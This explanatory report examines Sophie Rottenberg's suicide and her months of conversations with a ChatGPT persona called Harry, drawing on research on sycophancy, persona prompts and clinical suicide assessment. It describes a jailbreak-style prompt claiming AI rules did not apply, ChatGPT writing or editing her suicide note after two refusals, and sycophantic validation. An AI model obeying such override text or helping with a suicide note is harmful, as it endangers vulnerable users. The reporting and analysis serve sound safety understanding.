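# The death of Sophie Rottenberg and her conversations with a ChatGPT "therapist"

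## Chatbots as confidants, and what a therapist does when a client mentions suicide

Sophie Rottenberg was a 29-year-old American health policy analyst who died by suicide on 4 February 2025. That July her family found that she had confided for months in ChatGPT, which she had set up to act as a therapist called Harry. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, told the story in August 2025 in The New York Times' *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025); Chatterjee (2026), in *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis*, reported on the log, a saved record of nearly 1,800 pages, for the radio network NPR the following July, and NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) followed in August. (Anyone in the United States who is having thoughts of suicide can reach the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline by call, text or online chat.)

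ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot that its maker, OpenAI, sells for many uses and not as a health product. Several laws apply only to companion chatbots, which companies design or market for ongoing personal relationships, but people confide in general-purpose chatbots too. Tom Insel, a former head of the National Institute of Mental Health, told KFF Health News that OpenAI engineers had put the share of users who rely on ChatGPT for mental health support at 5% to 10%, which would be 40 to 80 million people. Insel's figure is second-hand, but OpenAI itself has published a narrower one. It says 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in any given week. NPR calculates that this is over 1.35 million people a week, if ChatGPT has 900 million users.

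Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that many people feel their troubles would burden others, and that a chatbot appeals to them because it is free, nonjudgmental and available at any hour.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model uses the whole conversation so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Developers first train it to do this on a very large amount of text. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model at that stage can continue a text in the voice of almost any character. Further training, called post-training, teaches it to play one character, a helpful AI assistant.

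OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. Staff first fine-tune a model on ideal replies written by people or earlier models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

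Safety behaviour comes from the same process. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, an OpenAI study, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke good conduct into yes-or-no statements, such as "the reply contains an apology" or "the reply is judgmental", and had a second model check each one. The results fed into the reward. When a user asked for methods of self-harm, the best-scoring reply acknowledged the person's emotional state, apologised and declined. The study used a simplified policy, so it illustrates the technique but does not document what OpenAI ran in ChatGPT. A trained safeguard is a strong tendency that can fail on a given day with a given wording.

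Separate programs called classifiers therefore check the text and estimate whether a passage falls into a forbidden category. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes using classifiers and human reviewers to find users who broke the company's rules, who could then be warned, suspended or banned. That system was meant to catch misuse, which does not include a person expressing despair. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) adds that the company automatically blocks replies that its classifiers flag as contrary to safety training, but acknowledges that classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is and that safety training can weaken over a very long conversation.

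### What OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to do in 2024

OpenAI set out its intentions in its *Model Spec* (2024). OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), dated 8 May, presented it as guidance for the researchers and trainers who shape the models. It was a first draft that the company had not yet used in that form, though parts of it came from documents already in use.

One of the draft's firm rules was that the assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm. In conversations about mental health, the assistant was to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources where relevant. It was not to change the subject, end the conversation or pretend to know what the user was going through.

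The draft included an example in which an American user writes that they have let everyone down and may be about to act on thoughts of suicide. The approved reply offers sympathy, suggests reaching out to a friend, relative or counsellor, gives crisis numbers and praises the courage it takes to ask for help. It contains no questions. One of the replies marked as bad begins, "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one." The passage does not provide for alerting another person.

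This fits OpenAI's later account that it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions, use supportive language and point people to help. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, give a different account in their lawsuit. Their lawyers' summary of it, *News Alert* (2025), alleges that earlier guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse such conversations outright and that OpenAI reversed this in May 2024 to keep users engaged. The two accounts may partly concern different things, since ChatGPT could refuse to supply a method and still continue the conversation.

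### What a persona prompt changes

A persona prompt is text that a user pastes into a chatbot to make it play a role. Rottenberg used a popular one from Reddit. The model generates its replies from the conversation, which includes the prompt, so the prompt can change the chatbot's name, tone, reply structure and claimed profession. It does not change the underlying model or give it clinical training, a licence, a supervisor or the ability to phone anyone.

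On paper, the safety rules also remain in force when a user assigns the model a persona. The 2024 Model Spec ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of developers who build on the model, then those of users, and a persona prompt is a user's instruction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which the company published eight days after Rottenberg's death, likewise has the model obey users except in categories that call for refusal or extra caution.

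Giving a chatbot a role can weaken habits it learned in training. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) questioned sixteen models, whose inner workings are public, about knowledge and expertise. With no role, or with a plain assistant role, the models said they were AIs in more than 99% of replies. With a professional role, the figure fell to 36%. Diep did not test a therapist role, and the rate varied widely among the roles tested: 60% for a financial adviser and 24% for a neurosurgeon. Adding one sentence that told the neurosurgeon to answer honestly if asked about its true nature raised disclosure from 23% to 67%.

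Lu and colleagues used the internal activity of three such models to measure how far each moved from its usual assistant character in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to it when asked for help with coding or writing. Therapy-like conversations drew them away, even without a persona prompt, and in one simulated exchange a model ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. The researchers also found that helpful professions, including therapists, lie close to the assistant character. Asking a chatbot to be a therapist may therefore be a smaller change than it sounds, and a long emotional conversation may matter more than the assigned role. Neither study tested ChatGPT, so applying this to Harry is a guess.

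### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and please the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training on human approval can increase it. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by a factor that grows exponentially with its score:

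new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is how hard the training pushes. If a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief half the time, and raters' habits give agreement a 0.2-point edge, training with β at 5 raises agreement to about 73%, so a small bias in the scores causes a large change in behaviour. The effect nearly vanishes if the model almost never agreed before training.

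*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between replies and found raters less biased toward agreement than this story suggests. In the collection with the strongest preference for agreement, people chose the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%; in another, the two were almost level. Much of the preference arose where agreeing was appropriate. Personal context had a clearer effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of an invented user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

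Their definition of inappropriate agreement is useful because it includes validating a person's view of themselves when that view should be challenged. If someone writes that they are a failure or a burden, a chatbot can't correct them by looking up a fact.

ChatGPT has had at least one clear episode of flattering its users. An update in April 2025, after Rottenberg's death, gave weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model began validating doubts and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and judged that the ratings had probably contributed to the change. Wright thinks chatbots flatter people for a commercial reason, to keep them engaged for as long as possible. OpenAI says that holding attention is not its goal. But a company that only wanted satisfied users could also produce flattery by accident if it relied on their ratings.

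### What a therapist does

Therapists also want clients to feel heard, but when a client mentions suicide, it becomes the focus of the session. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention nonprofit, told NPR that she would talk about the suicidal thoughts first. She would ask what they had been like that day, when the first one came and what had happened just before. The answers help show what triggers the thoughts.

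The therapist is also trying to separate things that everyday speech runs together:

- **Suicidal ideation** means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan or an intention to act. It ranges from a wish not to wake up to active thoughts of suicide.
- **A plan** means that the person has worked out some of the details.
- **Intent** is how far the person means to act.

Many people have ideation for years without intent. Intent can also appear quickly, with little planning.

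When a client mentions suicide, a therapist assesses the risk with structured questions about thoughts, plan, intent, means and history. Many US clinicians use a standard questionnaire, such as the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which starts with questions about the wish to be dead and moves on to suicidal thoughts with a specific plan and intent. Clinicians also ask about earlier attempts, recent losses, sleep, alcohol and drugs, and what is keeping the person from acting on the thoughts. They ask about suicide directly because research has not found that asking gives people the idea.

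Reiley faults ChatGPT for never doing such an assessment, which NPR describes as a way to find out how likely her daughter was to attempt suicide. But clinicians are poor at predicting which individuals will die by suicide, and they use the assessment mainly to decide how much care someone needs now. It also depends on honest answers. Reiley says that Rottenberg's human therapist had no idea she was suicidal.

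The therapist and client then write a short safety plan together. It lists the warning signs of a crisis, things the client can do alone to get through it, people and places that offer distraction, people to ask for help, and professionals or crisis services to contact. ChatGPT suggested that Rottenberg make a safety plan, but a therapist also asks the awkward questions about it, such as whether the client would really call a listed friend and what would stop them.

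The plan also covers access to means. It puts time and distance between the client and anything they might use to harm themselves, because the most dangerous period is often short and a delay can outlast it. Relatives frequently help with this step, with the client's agreement, so it is one of the ordinary ways a family learns that the client is at risk.

If that is not enough, the therapist can arrange more frequent sessions, a psychiatric appointment or a hospital stay. Most clinicians try for voluntary admission first. For involuntary admission, state law generally requires a mental illness and a serious danger to the person or to others, along with a medical examination and a route to court review. A therapist can usually start that process by calling emergency services, but hospital physicians decide on admission. Reiley writes in The New York Times that a human therapist in Harry's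 place might have encouraged inpatient treatment or had her daughter committed. She adds that fear of either outcome may have kept Sophie from telling her real therapist that she was suicidal.

### Confidentiality and the duty to protect

Reiley also writes that most human therapists work under a code that includes "mandatory reporting rules". This considerably simplifies the law. Mandatory reporting usually refers to the abuse of children or vulnerable adults. When a client is at risk of suicide, much of the law allows therapists to alert others but does not require it. For example, the federal health privacy rule, known as HIPAA, lets a clinician who sees a serious and imminent threat tell someone able to prevent it, including a relative.

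The "duty to protect" originally concerned danger to other people. In 1976, in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Some states have since imposed a duty, while others only allow disclosure. In 1978, in *Bellah v. Greenson*, a California appeals court declined to require therapists to warn the parents of a suicidal patient.

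The law is complicated in New York, where Rottenberg was living and seeing a therapist. The New York State Senate's *Clinical records; confidentiality* lets a treating psychiatrist or psychologist inform the police and an "endangered individual" when a patient presents a serious and imminent danger to that individual. This wording fits a threat to someone else better than a risk to the patient. An earlier text of the section, in Justia's *2014 New York Laws* (2014), states that the provision creates no obligation.

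New York does have one mandatory report that covers harm to self. Under section 9.46 of its Mental Hygiene Law (New York State Senate, *Reports of substantial risk or threat of harm by mental health professionals*), clinicians must notify a county official when they judge that a patient is likely to do something that would cause serious harm to self or others. Ideation alone does not meet that test, though a stated plan with intent might. The report puts the patient's name into a gun-control database, and Nassau County's *Article 9.46* warns practitioners that it "does not trigger any other action" and will not bring emergency help. *The NYSPA Report*, the state psychiatric association's column in Behavioral Health News, objected that the law required no notice to local police or potential victims. Monroe County's *Reporting under NYS Mental Hygiene Law 9.46* reminds clinicians that filing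 a report does not replace their normal clinical practice.

Some legislators have proposed requiring more of practitioners. A 2021 New York State Senate bill would have required them to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk when a client directly communicates a threat of serious, imminent harm to self. LegiPlex, which tracks legislation, lists a similar bill from the 2025–2026 session.

Day to day, therapists work under the ordinary professional duty of competent care, which requires them to assess a client's risk of suicide and respond to it. A clinician who ignores an evident danger can face a malpractice claim or a licensing complaint. Therapists can respond by telling a relative without the client's consent, but they generally do so only when the danger is serious and imminent. If a client mentions suicidal thoughts but has no plan or intent, the therapist will usually keep the confidence,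 continue asking about the thoughts, and ask whether someone at home could know.

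## October 2024 to February 2025: what Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT and how it answered

Rottenberg had no history of mental illness when she quit her job in Washington in May 2024 for what she called a "microretirement". She was an only child. Her mother, Reiley, described her in The New York Times as very funny and wrote that she carried miniature rubber hands to slip into group photographs. On 27 June she stood on the summit of Kilimanjaro. In *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter's ChatGPT Log*, Hepburn's interview with her for the podcast CrisisTalk, Reiley also described a month of intensive yoga in Thailand and a tour of American national parks.

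*My daughter used ChatGPT as a therapist, then took her own life* (The Times, London, 2025), which draws on an interview with Reiley, gives the fullest chronology of what came next. Rottenberg returned to her flat in Washington and could not find work. It was an election year, and Reiley says health policy employers were waiting to hire until they knew who had won. Her daughter had been "a little bit cocky" about how easily she would find a job, so some anxiety and poor sleep seemed natural.

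She had already used ChatGPT to draw up a training plan for the Kilimanjaro climb, help with work emails and answer a question about sweetening a kale smoothie. NPR, which has the whole log, found that she mostly used it as a personal assistant, for recipes, her résumé and cover letters, and later for puppy names. Only some of the log's 1,800 pages are therapy conversations, and the published accounts don't include a count of them.

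### The therapist prompt

The Times reports that in about October, Rottenberg took a therapist prompt from the discussion site Reddit and pasted the full text into ChatGPT. But the same article says she used ChatGPT as a therapist for five months, which would mean she started in early September, and NPR dates one of her messages to Harry to "early that fall".

Other people also used ChatGPT for therapeutic purposes, and Luo, Ghosh and colleagues studied some of them through Reddit posts in *Shaping ChatGPT into my Digital Therapist*. Rottenberg's prompt was widely available and already included the name Harry. Reiley writes that her daughter was not in love with Harry and that the relationship was practical.

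The prompt told the model that it was a real therapist, the best in the world, and that the usual rules for AI did not apply to it. It asked for personal guidance on the user's problems. Reiley, paraphrasing from memory in RNZ's *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note*, says the prompt also said Harry had a thousand years of knowledge about human behaviour and told him above all to keep the user's confidence. The Times reports that the prompt also told Harry not to refer the user to any outside medical professional.

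Telling a model that its rules no longer apply is a common kind of jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past safety training. Nothing suggests that Rottenberg picked the prompt for that line, and people who copy a popular prompt may barely read it.

ChatGPT took the role and wrote, "I am Harry, your personal therapist, and I'm here to support you." It asked what it should call her.

The request for confidentiality made no technical difference, because ChatGPT could not have contacted anyone. It might have affected how safe Rottenberg felt writing to it, but the published messages don't show whether it did.

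### October: sleep, anxiety and a morning routine

In mid-October Rottenberg met her mother in La Jolla, California, at a surprise birthday party for a family friend. Late that night she told Reiley that she was anxious and sleeping badly. Reiley attributed this to the job search. For the rest of the weekend Rottenberg led the party games, and Reiley told The Times that no one would have known anything was wrong.

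Her early requests to Harry were about habits. She wrote that she wanted to wake up "feeling emotionally regulated" and asked for a morning routine. She suggested most of the activities herself: meditation, journaling, morning light, 32 ounces of water, and a daily cold plunge or sauna. ChatGPT arranged them into a three-point plan with options under each point. In an excerpt that Chatterjee broadcast, it told her to choose one or two practices and commit to them every morning. Chatterjee calls this reasonable, evidence-based advice and adds that it is unclear whether Rottenberg followed it.

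Reiley writes that ChatGPT's health advice included hydration, movement, nutrient-rich food, gratitude lists and a good deal about alternate nostril breathing. When Rottenberg wrote that she felt terrible that day, ChatGPT said it was sorry and asked what was weighing on her and how her body and mind were feeling. When she wrote that she could not get out of an "anxiety spiral", it suggested slowing down and taking "a small step together".

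In the month before Thanksgiving she was also losing hair and muscle mass, and blood tests showed hormonal imbalances. In *The complications and risks of relationships with AI chatbots*, a PBS News Hour report by Sy, Fecteau and Bloom, Reiley also mentioned "strange tingling sensations". The family could not tell whether depression was disturbing her hormones or a hormonal disorder, perhaps a pituitary tumour or an adrenal problem, was causing both the physical symptoms and the low mood. Her father, Jonathan Rottenberg, a psychologist who studies depression at Cornell University and has had it himself, was hopeful. He said that if it was depression, they had caught it early. The doctors were still looking for a diagnosis when she died.

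Throughout the fall and winter, she also asked ChatGPT medical questions. According to NPR, she asked when and how to take psychiatric drugs, sleep medication and supplements, what doses Harry recommended, and whether any of them might interact. Reiley objects that ChatGPT answered as though it were a qualified professional, though she acknowledges that her daughter was asking for this advice. The accounts include no drug names or doses, so an outsider cannot tell whether the answers were accurate or agreed with what her doctors had told her.

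### The first disclosure and the six-step reply

That fall Rottenberg wrote, "I intermittently have suicidal thoughts." She said she wanted to get better but felt the thoughts stood in the way of committing to it, and she asked what to do. The message expressed suicidal ideation but no plan or intent.

ChatGPT's reply began, "I want to acknowledge how brave you are for sharing this." It said that such thoughts could feel overwhelming and isolating but did not define her capacity to heal. A six-step roadmap followed. The first step was to seek professional support, by talking to a therapist or counsellor and by asking a psychiatrist or doctor about medication. The second was a safety plan in three parts:

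- identify what sets the thoughts off
- list ways of coping, such as breathing exercises, journaling, cold plunges or reaching out to a friend
- write down emergency contacts, among them friends, relatives and 988

NPR says the roadmap also included advice to reframe her thoughts. Reiley writes that elsewhere in the log, ChatGPT advised Sophie to limit her access to anything she might use to harm herself.

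Cold plunges are not a standard item in a safety plan, but Rottenberg had asked for them in her morning routine, so the model was probably drawing on what she had already told it. This made the plan look personal, although the model had not asked her anything about the thoughts themselves.

The reply also closely resembles the one OpenAI approved for a suicidal user in its draft Model Spec. Both praise the user's courage and give a crisis number. It is not known whether Sophie ever contacted 988. Reiley thinks her daughter found the advice easy to ignore, probably because so much of it was in bullet points.

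### What became of the instruction not to refer her

The first item on Harry's list was to see an outside professional, which is hard to reconcile with the persona prompt's instruction not to refer the user to one.

Excerpts from the log show that ChatGPT recommended a therapist, a psychiatrist and 988 to Rottenberg, and later urged her to contact someone immediately. Scripps News' *Families and lawmakers grapple* (2025) contradicts this. It reported that OpenAI says it programs ChatGPT to direct users in crisis to hotlines, but that Rottenberg had told it not to and the program "appears to have respected" her instruction.

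ChatGPT repeatedly recommended that Sophie see a therapist. The confusion about this may come from the word "refer". Reiley told The Times that one of Harry's biggest flaws was that it could not refer her daughter to mental health professionals, but she meant that it could not contact anyone on Sophie's behalf, and she went on to explain that chatbots have no mechanism for alerting the authorities.

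Rottenberg had pasted in a prompt meant to switch off ChatGPT's safeguards, but it still advised her to seek help. On this point, at least, the model's training seems to have outweighed the prompt, as OpenAI said it should. This weakens one possible defence of the product, that she had disabled the safeguards herself.

The instruction may also have had less effect as the conversation grew, or she may have started new conversations without pasting the prompt again, though the messages addressed to Harry make that less likely for the most important conversations. Even if the prompt failed to suppress referrals, it could have affected other parts of ChatGPT's answers, such as how confidently it discussed medication. Testing this would require sending the same messages to the same model with and without the prompt.

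### Early November: a stated plan

The New York Times dates the next message to "sometime around early November". Rottenberg told Harry that she was planning to kill herself after Thanksgiving. In the same sentence she said that she really didn't want to, because of "how much it would destroy my family".

Thanksgiving fell on 28 November, so she wrote this perhaps three or four weeks ahead. Unlike her first statement, it gave an intention, a rough date and a strong reason against acting. A therapist would have wanted to hear more about all three.

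ChatGPT answered, "I urge you to reach out to someone", and added that she should do it right then if she could. It told her she did not have to face the pain alone and that her life had worth even if she could not feel it. It ended by asking how it could continue to support her.

The reply, as Reiley printed it, contains no question about the plan and no crisis number. It is less detailed than the six-step answer to the milder message, although Reiley may have shortened it for the newspaper. It also doesn't specify whether "someone" meant a friend, a parent, Sophie's therapist or a hotline.

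In later interviews, Reiley recalled these exchanges slightly differently. She told Hepburn that ChatGPT called her daughter brave for telling it about the plan. In the essay and the text NPR quotes, ChatGPT praised her daughter's bravery in reply to the earlier message about intermittent thoughts. Reiley also told RNZ that her daughter "would write things like" a list of everything good in her life, including a loving family, close friends, financial security and physical health, followed by the plan. That may be another message or an expanded memory of this one. The quoted text is better evidence than her spoken recollections where they differ.

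### "And don't plan on it"

Rottenberg also told Harry that she was seeing a human therapist but was not being truthful with her. She wrote that she had not opened up to anyone about her suicidal ideation and did not plan to.

This message is also undated. It was most likely written before mid-December, because its content was no longer true after that. Whiteside, the psychologist who read the log for NPR, found that ChatGPT did not explore why Sophie wanted to keep the thoughts from her therapist.

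It isn't clear who that therapist was. NPR says that Rottenberg's father helped her find a local one after she moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. But The Times says she was already seeing a therapist while she lived alone, and Reiley's essay refers to her daughter's "therapists," plural. She may have had one in Washington and another in Ithaca. If so, New York's confidentiality rules would not necessarily have governed the therapist she was seeing in November.

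### The December crisis

By Thanksgiving Rottenberg had begun using the word "depression". In early December she found a job in healthcare, but it was fully remote. She looked forward to meeting her colleagues at the Christmas party, then learned that it would be on Zoom.

Her parents persuaded her to come home early for Christmas, on 14 December. At 9.30 that evening she emailed her new employer to resign. She then called her parents from West Virginia and told them she was suicidal.

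Accounts of the call differ on how close Sophie said she was to acting. According to The Times, she told her parents that she was about to end her life. In Reiley's interview with Hepburn, Sophie said that she had considered it, but the thought had passed and she was fine. She could have said both in one long conversation. Her parents drove to West Virginia to collect her, and on the way home they kept asking what had happened. The call came 16 days after Thanksgiving, within the period she had named to ChatGPT some weeks before, which her parents had no way of knowing.

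The sources also disagree about when she moved home, and the difference affects how to picture the earlier months:

| Account | When she came home |
|---|---|
| Chatterjee, July 2026 | By Thanksgiving, then moved in with her parents |
| NPR, August 2026 | In the fall of 2024, as her mental health began to unravel |
| The Times, 2025 | Lived alone until 14 December |
| Scripps News, 2025 | At the end of 2024, for the holidays |

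The December date is the most convincing. The Times gives it along with details that depend on it, such as the agreement to come home early, and Reiley gave Hepburn the same date for the call. A visit at Thanksgiving followed by a return to Washington would explain most of the disagreement. If that is right, Rottenberg was living alone when she told ChatGPT about her plan, and she then lived with her family for a little over seven weeks.

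### What her parents knew afterwards

Some reports omit the December crisis. Neither of NPR's reports mentions it, and the headline of the longer one says Sophie told no one except ChatGPT. Scripps News opens by saying that nobody knew she was considering suicide, and quotes Reiley as saying that no one ever thought her daughter was at risk of self-harm.

Reiley's essay contradicts the strongest form of that claim. She writes that in December her daughter "told us she was suicidal" and described "a riptide of dark feelings". Rottenberg's first concern was to reassure her parents, so she told them they didn't have to worry, presented the crisis as past and said she was committed to living.

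The versions are mostly consistent if her parents knew about one frightening night and believed it was over. Reiley told The Times that they had no inkling of an ongoing struggle with suicidal ideation, and they learned from the log that it had begun well before December.

Her statement that the human therapist "had no idea that she was suicidal" is harder to date. It fits what a therapist might have known in the fall. If it refers to January, the therapist either had not heard about the call from West Virginia or had heard the same reassuring version as everyone else, and it is not clear from the accounts which is true.

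### January in Ithaca

At her parents' house, Rottenberg seemed to improve. She volunteered at a soup kitchen and started an acting class, and the family got a Bernedoodle puppy, partly to give her something to look after. Reiley said she got up every day and did things. On slow mornings, her parents went in to snuggle with her and noticed that she had already been on her phone for a while. It didn't occur to Reiley that Rottenberg was spending that time talking to a chatbot.

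Her parents asked her to list small things she would do for herself each day, such as drinking a big glass of water or getting sunlight on her face, in the hope that they would add up. She came back with what Reiley remembers as a beautiful, well-thought-out list. Her parents took it as a sign that her thinking was sound, but later learned from the log that ChatGPT had generated it.

Reiley told The Times that the list kept them from recognising how serious the crisis was, and she told Sy and colleagues that her daughter had used ChatGPT like an Instagram filter. But ChatGPT could have been organising Rottenberg's own ideas. In the fall, before her parents requested anything, she had asked for a routine that included water and morning light. Her parents could not tell from the list how much effort it had taken or whether she believed in any of it.

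Little of the published material can be dated to these weeks apart from the list, the puppy names and perhaps the note. No quoted message clearly shows whether she told Harry about the night of 14 December, or what she said if she did.

Rottenberg died on 4 February 2025. Her parents went to work that day, and she was supposed to pick her mother up later for a trip to the library. When she did not come or answer her phone, her father went home and found that she had left notes.

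### The requests for a note

Sophie's parents felt from the first reading that something was wrong with the note she left them. Reiley found it flat and full of platitudes, and thought it didn't sound like her daughter. Five months later, they learned from the chat log that Sophie had asked ChatGPT to help her improve it.

Accounts differ on whether ChatGPT wrote Rottenberg's suicide note or revised her draft. NPR reports that ChatGPT refused her first two requests to write a note, and that on the third it wrote the one she left. Reiley writes in her essay that her daughter asked Harry, the ChatGPT "therapist," to "improve" her note. In The Times, Reiley says Rottenberg gave ChatGPT her own thoughts, which sounded much more like her, and asked it to rewrite them in a way that would hurt her family less. In RTÉ's *The real-life dangers of AI therapy*, Reiley describes the original as a stream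 of consciousness.

The two versions are compatible. Rottenberg may have twice asked ChatGPT to write a note from scratch and been refused, then supplied a draft and asked for an edit. That order would help explain why ChatGPT edited the note, since it had been polishing her cover letters for months and a request to soften a letter to one's parents resembles ordinary editing. But the draft may have made its purpose obvious, in which case the model helped with something it had already refused to do. The accounts describe the three requests without quoting them and don't specify whether they came minutes or weeks apart.

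Either way, the two refusals show that ChatGPT's training led it to refuse this kind of request, at least in some wordings. But training only makes refusal more likely, so asking again can be enough to get the model to comply. If a model refused such a request four times out of five, three independent tries would produce at least one acceptance about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). This refusal rate is hypothetical, and tries within one conversation are not really independent, because the model's earlier refusals are part of the text it works from.

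Newstalk's *Daughter takes her own life after using ChatGPT as therapist* (2025), a short introduction to a radio interview, states that Rottenberg's parents believe a chatbot was advising her on how to end her life. None of the exchanges quoted from the log show this, and the advice to limit her access to means is evidence against it. Reiley has told interviewers about another bereaved woman whose husband asked a chatbot about a suicide method, and the Newstalk summary may have confused the two cases.

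### Dates, readers and the model

Reiley told The Times that none of the messages, which she estimates number in the thousands, has a date. She could follow her daughter's decline through them, but the order of events during the fall depends on her reading and on clues in the text, such as mentions of Thanksgiving or the puppy. ChatGPT's data export normally includes a time for each message, so the dates may be recoverable from the account.

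Few people have read the log. The family and Rottenberg's best friend have it, and Reiley gave it to NPR, which showed it to Whiteside. Everyone else depends on the passages they chose to quote, a tiny fraction of the 1,800 pages and naturally the most striking ones. In a statement to NPR, OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and did not dispute the account.

No one has confirmed which model wrote the replies, but it was probably a version of GPT-4o. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, notes that since August 2024 OpenAI has offered developers the GPT-4o model used in ChatGPT, under a label that always points to the latest version. The model therefore changed over time, and Harry may have run on a different version in February than in October. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced that GPT-4o would be removed from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, so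 testers can no longer try Rottenberg's messages on it there.

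## July 2025 to August 2026: the log is found, published and read by clinicians

For five months after Sophie's death, her parents and her best friend searched her phone, outgoing mail, journals and voice memos for an explanation. Reiley told Hepburn that, at her age, it hadn't occurred to her to look at a chatbot. One weekend in July 2025, the friend came to Ithaca to go camping with the family and asked to check one more thing on Sophie's laptop. Reiley told The Times that when the friend came back about an hour later, she knew at once that the friend had found something.

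Reiley told NPR that her first reaction to the log was "blind rage". She had been a journalist for 32 years, mostly writing about food, and she calls herself an amateur on AI and mental health. Within weeks she wrote an essay, which The New York Times published on 18 August 2025. The newspaper was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time and disclosed this below the essay. Reiley quoted several exchanges from the log and asked, among other things, whether OpenAI should have programmed ChatGPT to alert someone.

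### How the story spread

Other outlets soon covered Reiley's essay. *Woman Kills Herself After Talking to OpenAI's AI Therapist*, by Tangermann, retold it for the technology site Futurism. The headline wrongly implies that OpenAI offered a therapist, which Reiley had not claimed. Harry came from a prompt on Reddit. RNZ and two Irish broadcasters interviewed Reiley, and The Times followed in September and Scripps News in late October. People with similar stories began contacting her. One said a partner had spent 15 hours a day on ChatGPT and pulled away from the family.

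Nearly all of this coverage rests on the essay or on interviews with Reiley, so the number of articles adds little independent confirmation.

NPR covered the story in a broadcast on 27 July 2026 and a longer article on 18 August, about a year after it became public. Reiley had given NPR the whole log, which earlier reporters did not have. NPR quoted more of the six-step reply, reported that ChatGPT had twice refused to write a note, and showed the log to the psychologist Ursula Whiteside.

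Chatterjee also reported that on 27 June 2026, exactly two years after Sophie reached the summit of Kilimanjaro, Reiley and her own best friend climbed the mountain and spread Sophie's ashes there.

### Reiley's criticisms of the replies

Reiley objects to ChatGPT calling itself a therapist, or presenting itself as anyone at all. "There's no me," she told Hepburn. She thinks chatbots should frequently remind users that they are not people. In Scientific American's *Why ChatGPT Shouldn't Be Your Therapist*, Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association similarly complains that a chatbot calling itself a psychologist can sound very convincing. The title "therapist" probably didn't deceive Rottenberg, who had pasted it in herself and also used ChatGPT to edit cover letters. But it may have made the advice sound more authoritative, which matters most for her questions about psychiatric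 drugs and doses.

Reiley is also angry that ChatGPT called her daughter brave for disclosing suicidal thoughts. NPR quotes another reply that calls opening up "deeply courageous". Reiley says Sophie was doing the opposite of something brave, using the chatbot as a release valve so that she could keep her secret from everyone else. That is a harsh way to describe someone so ill, but the point is sound. A client who tells a counsellor has told a person, and praise makes it easier to tell another, whereas the same praise from a chatbot rewards telling the chatbot. ChatGPT could have praised Sophie and also asked which person she might tell next.

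Reiley also says that ChatGPT never challenged her daughter's distorted thinking. She believes Sophie felt that she'd had every advantage, had ruined it all through greed, and had disappointed the people around her. Reiley thinks ChatGPT's sympathetic replies amounted to telling Sophie she was right.

The published exchanges support only part of this. Sophie doesn't state those beliefs in any of them, and ChatGPT's sympathy doesn't show that it agreed with them. ChatGPT told her that her life had worth and that suicidal thoughts did not define her capacity to heal, which contradicts a low opinion of oneself. But it never asked why she saw herself as she did. Reiley told RNZ that a therapist who heard Sophie list all the good things in her life, followed by a plan to end it, would have asked what felt so irredeemably broken.

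Reiley also criticizes the length of the bulleted replies, comparing them to long emails, which people are less inclined to deal with. She thinks much of the advice was far too mild, and told The Times that you don't suggest gratitude journaling to someone who has named the day they plan to kill themselves. No published exchange shows ChatGPT suggesting it in direct reply to Rottenberg's stated plan. Rottenberg had asked for lists herself when she wanted a morning routine, but ChatGPT then used much the same format to answer a message about suicide.

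Reiley told RNZ that OpenAI could simply program the chatbot to say it wasn't authorised to help with a suicide note. ChatGPT had already refused twice, so the problem was that it didn't refuse consistently. A fixed refusal would also have left a warning sign unaddressed, since the Columbia scale counts writing a suicide note as preparation for an attempt. None of the accounts mentions ChatGPT responding to any of the three requests by asking whether Sophie was safe.

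In her essay, Reiley credited ChatGPT with many of the right suggestions and wrote that its tips may have helped some. She also wrote that Harry didn't kill Sophie, and she told The Times that she was not blaming AI for the death and that the technology would probably do more good than harm. A year later, Chatterjee reported that Reiley still did not believe ChatGPT had caused the death, though she thought her daughter might have confided more in people without it. Reiley and her husband chose not to sue. She considers a product faulty if millions of vulnerable people use it and it could harm them.

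### What Whiteside saw in the log

Whiteside told NPR that ChatGPT was responding to Sophie's request and not necessarily to her state of mind. The quoted exchanges support this. ChatGPT gave Sophie a routine when she asked for one, and suggested things to do when she asked what to do about suicidal thoughts.

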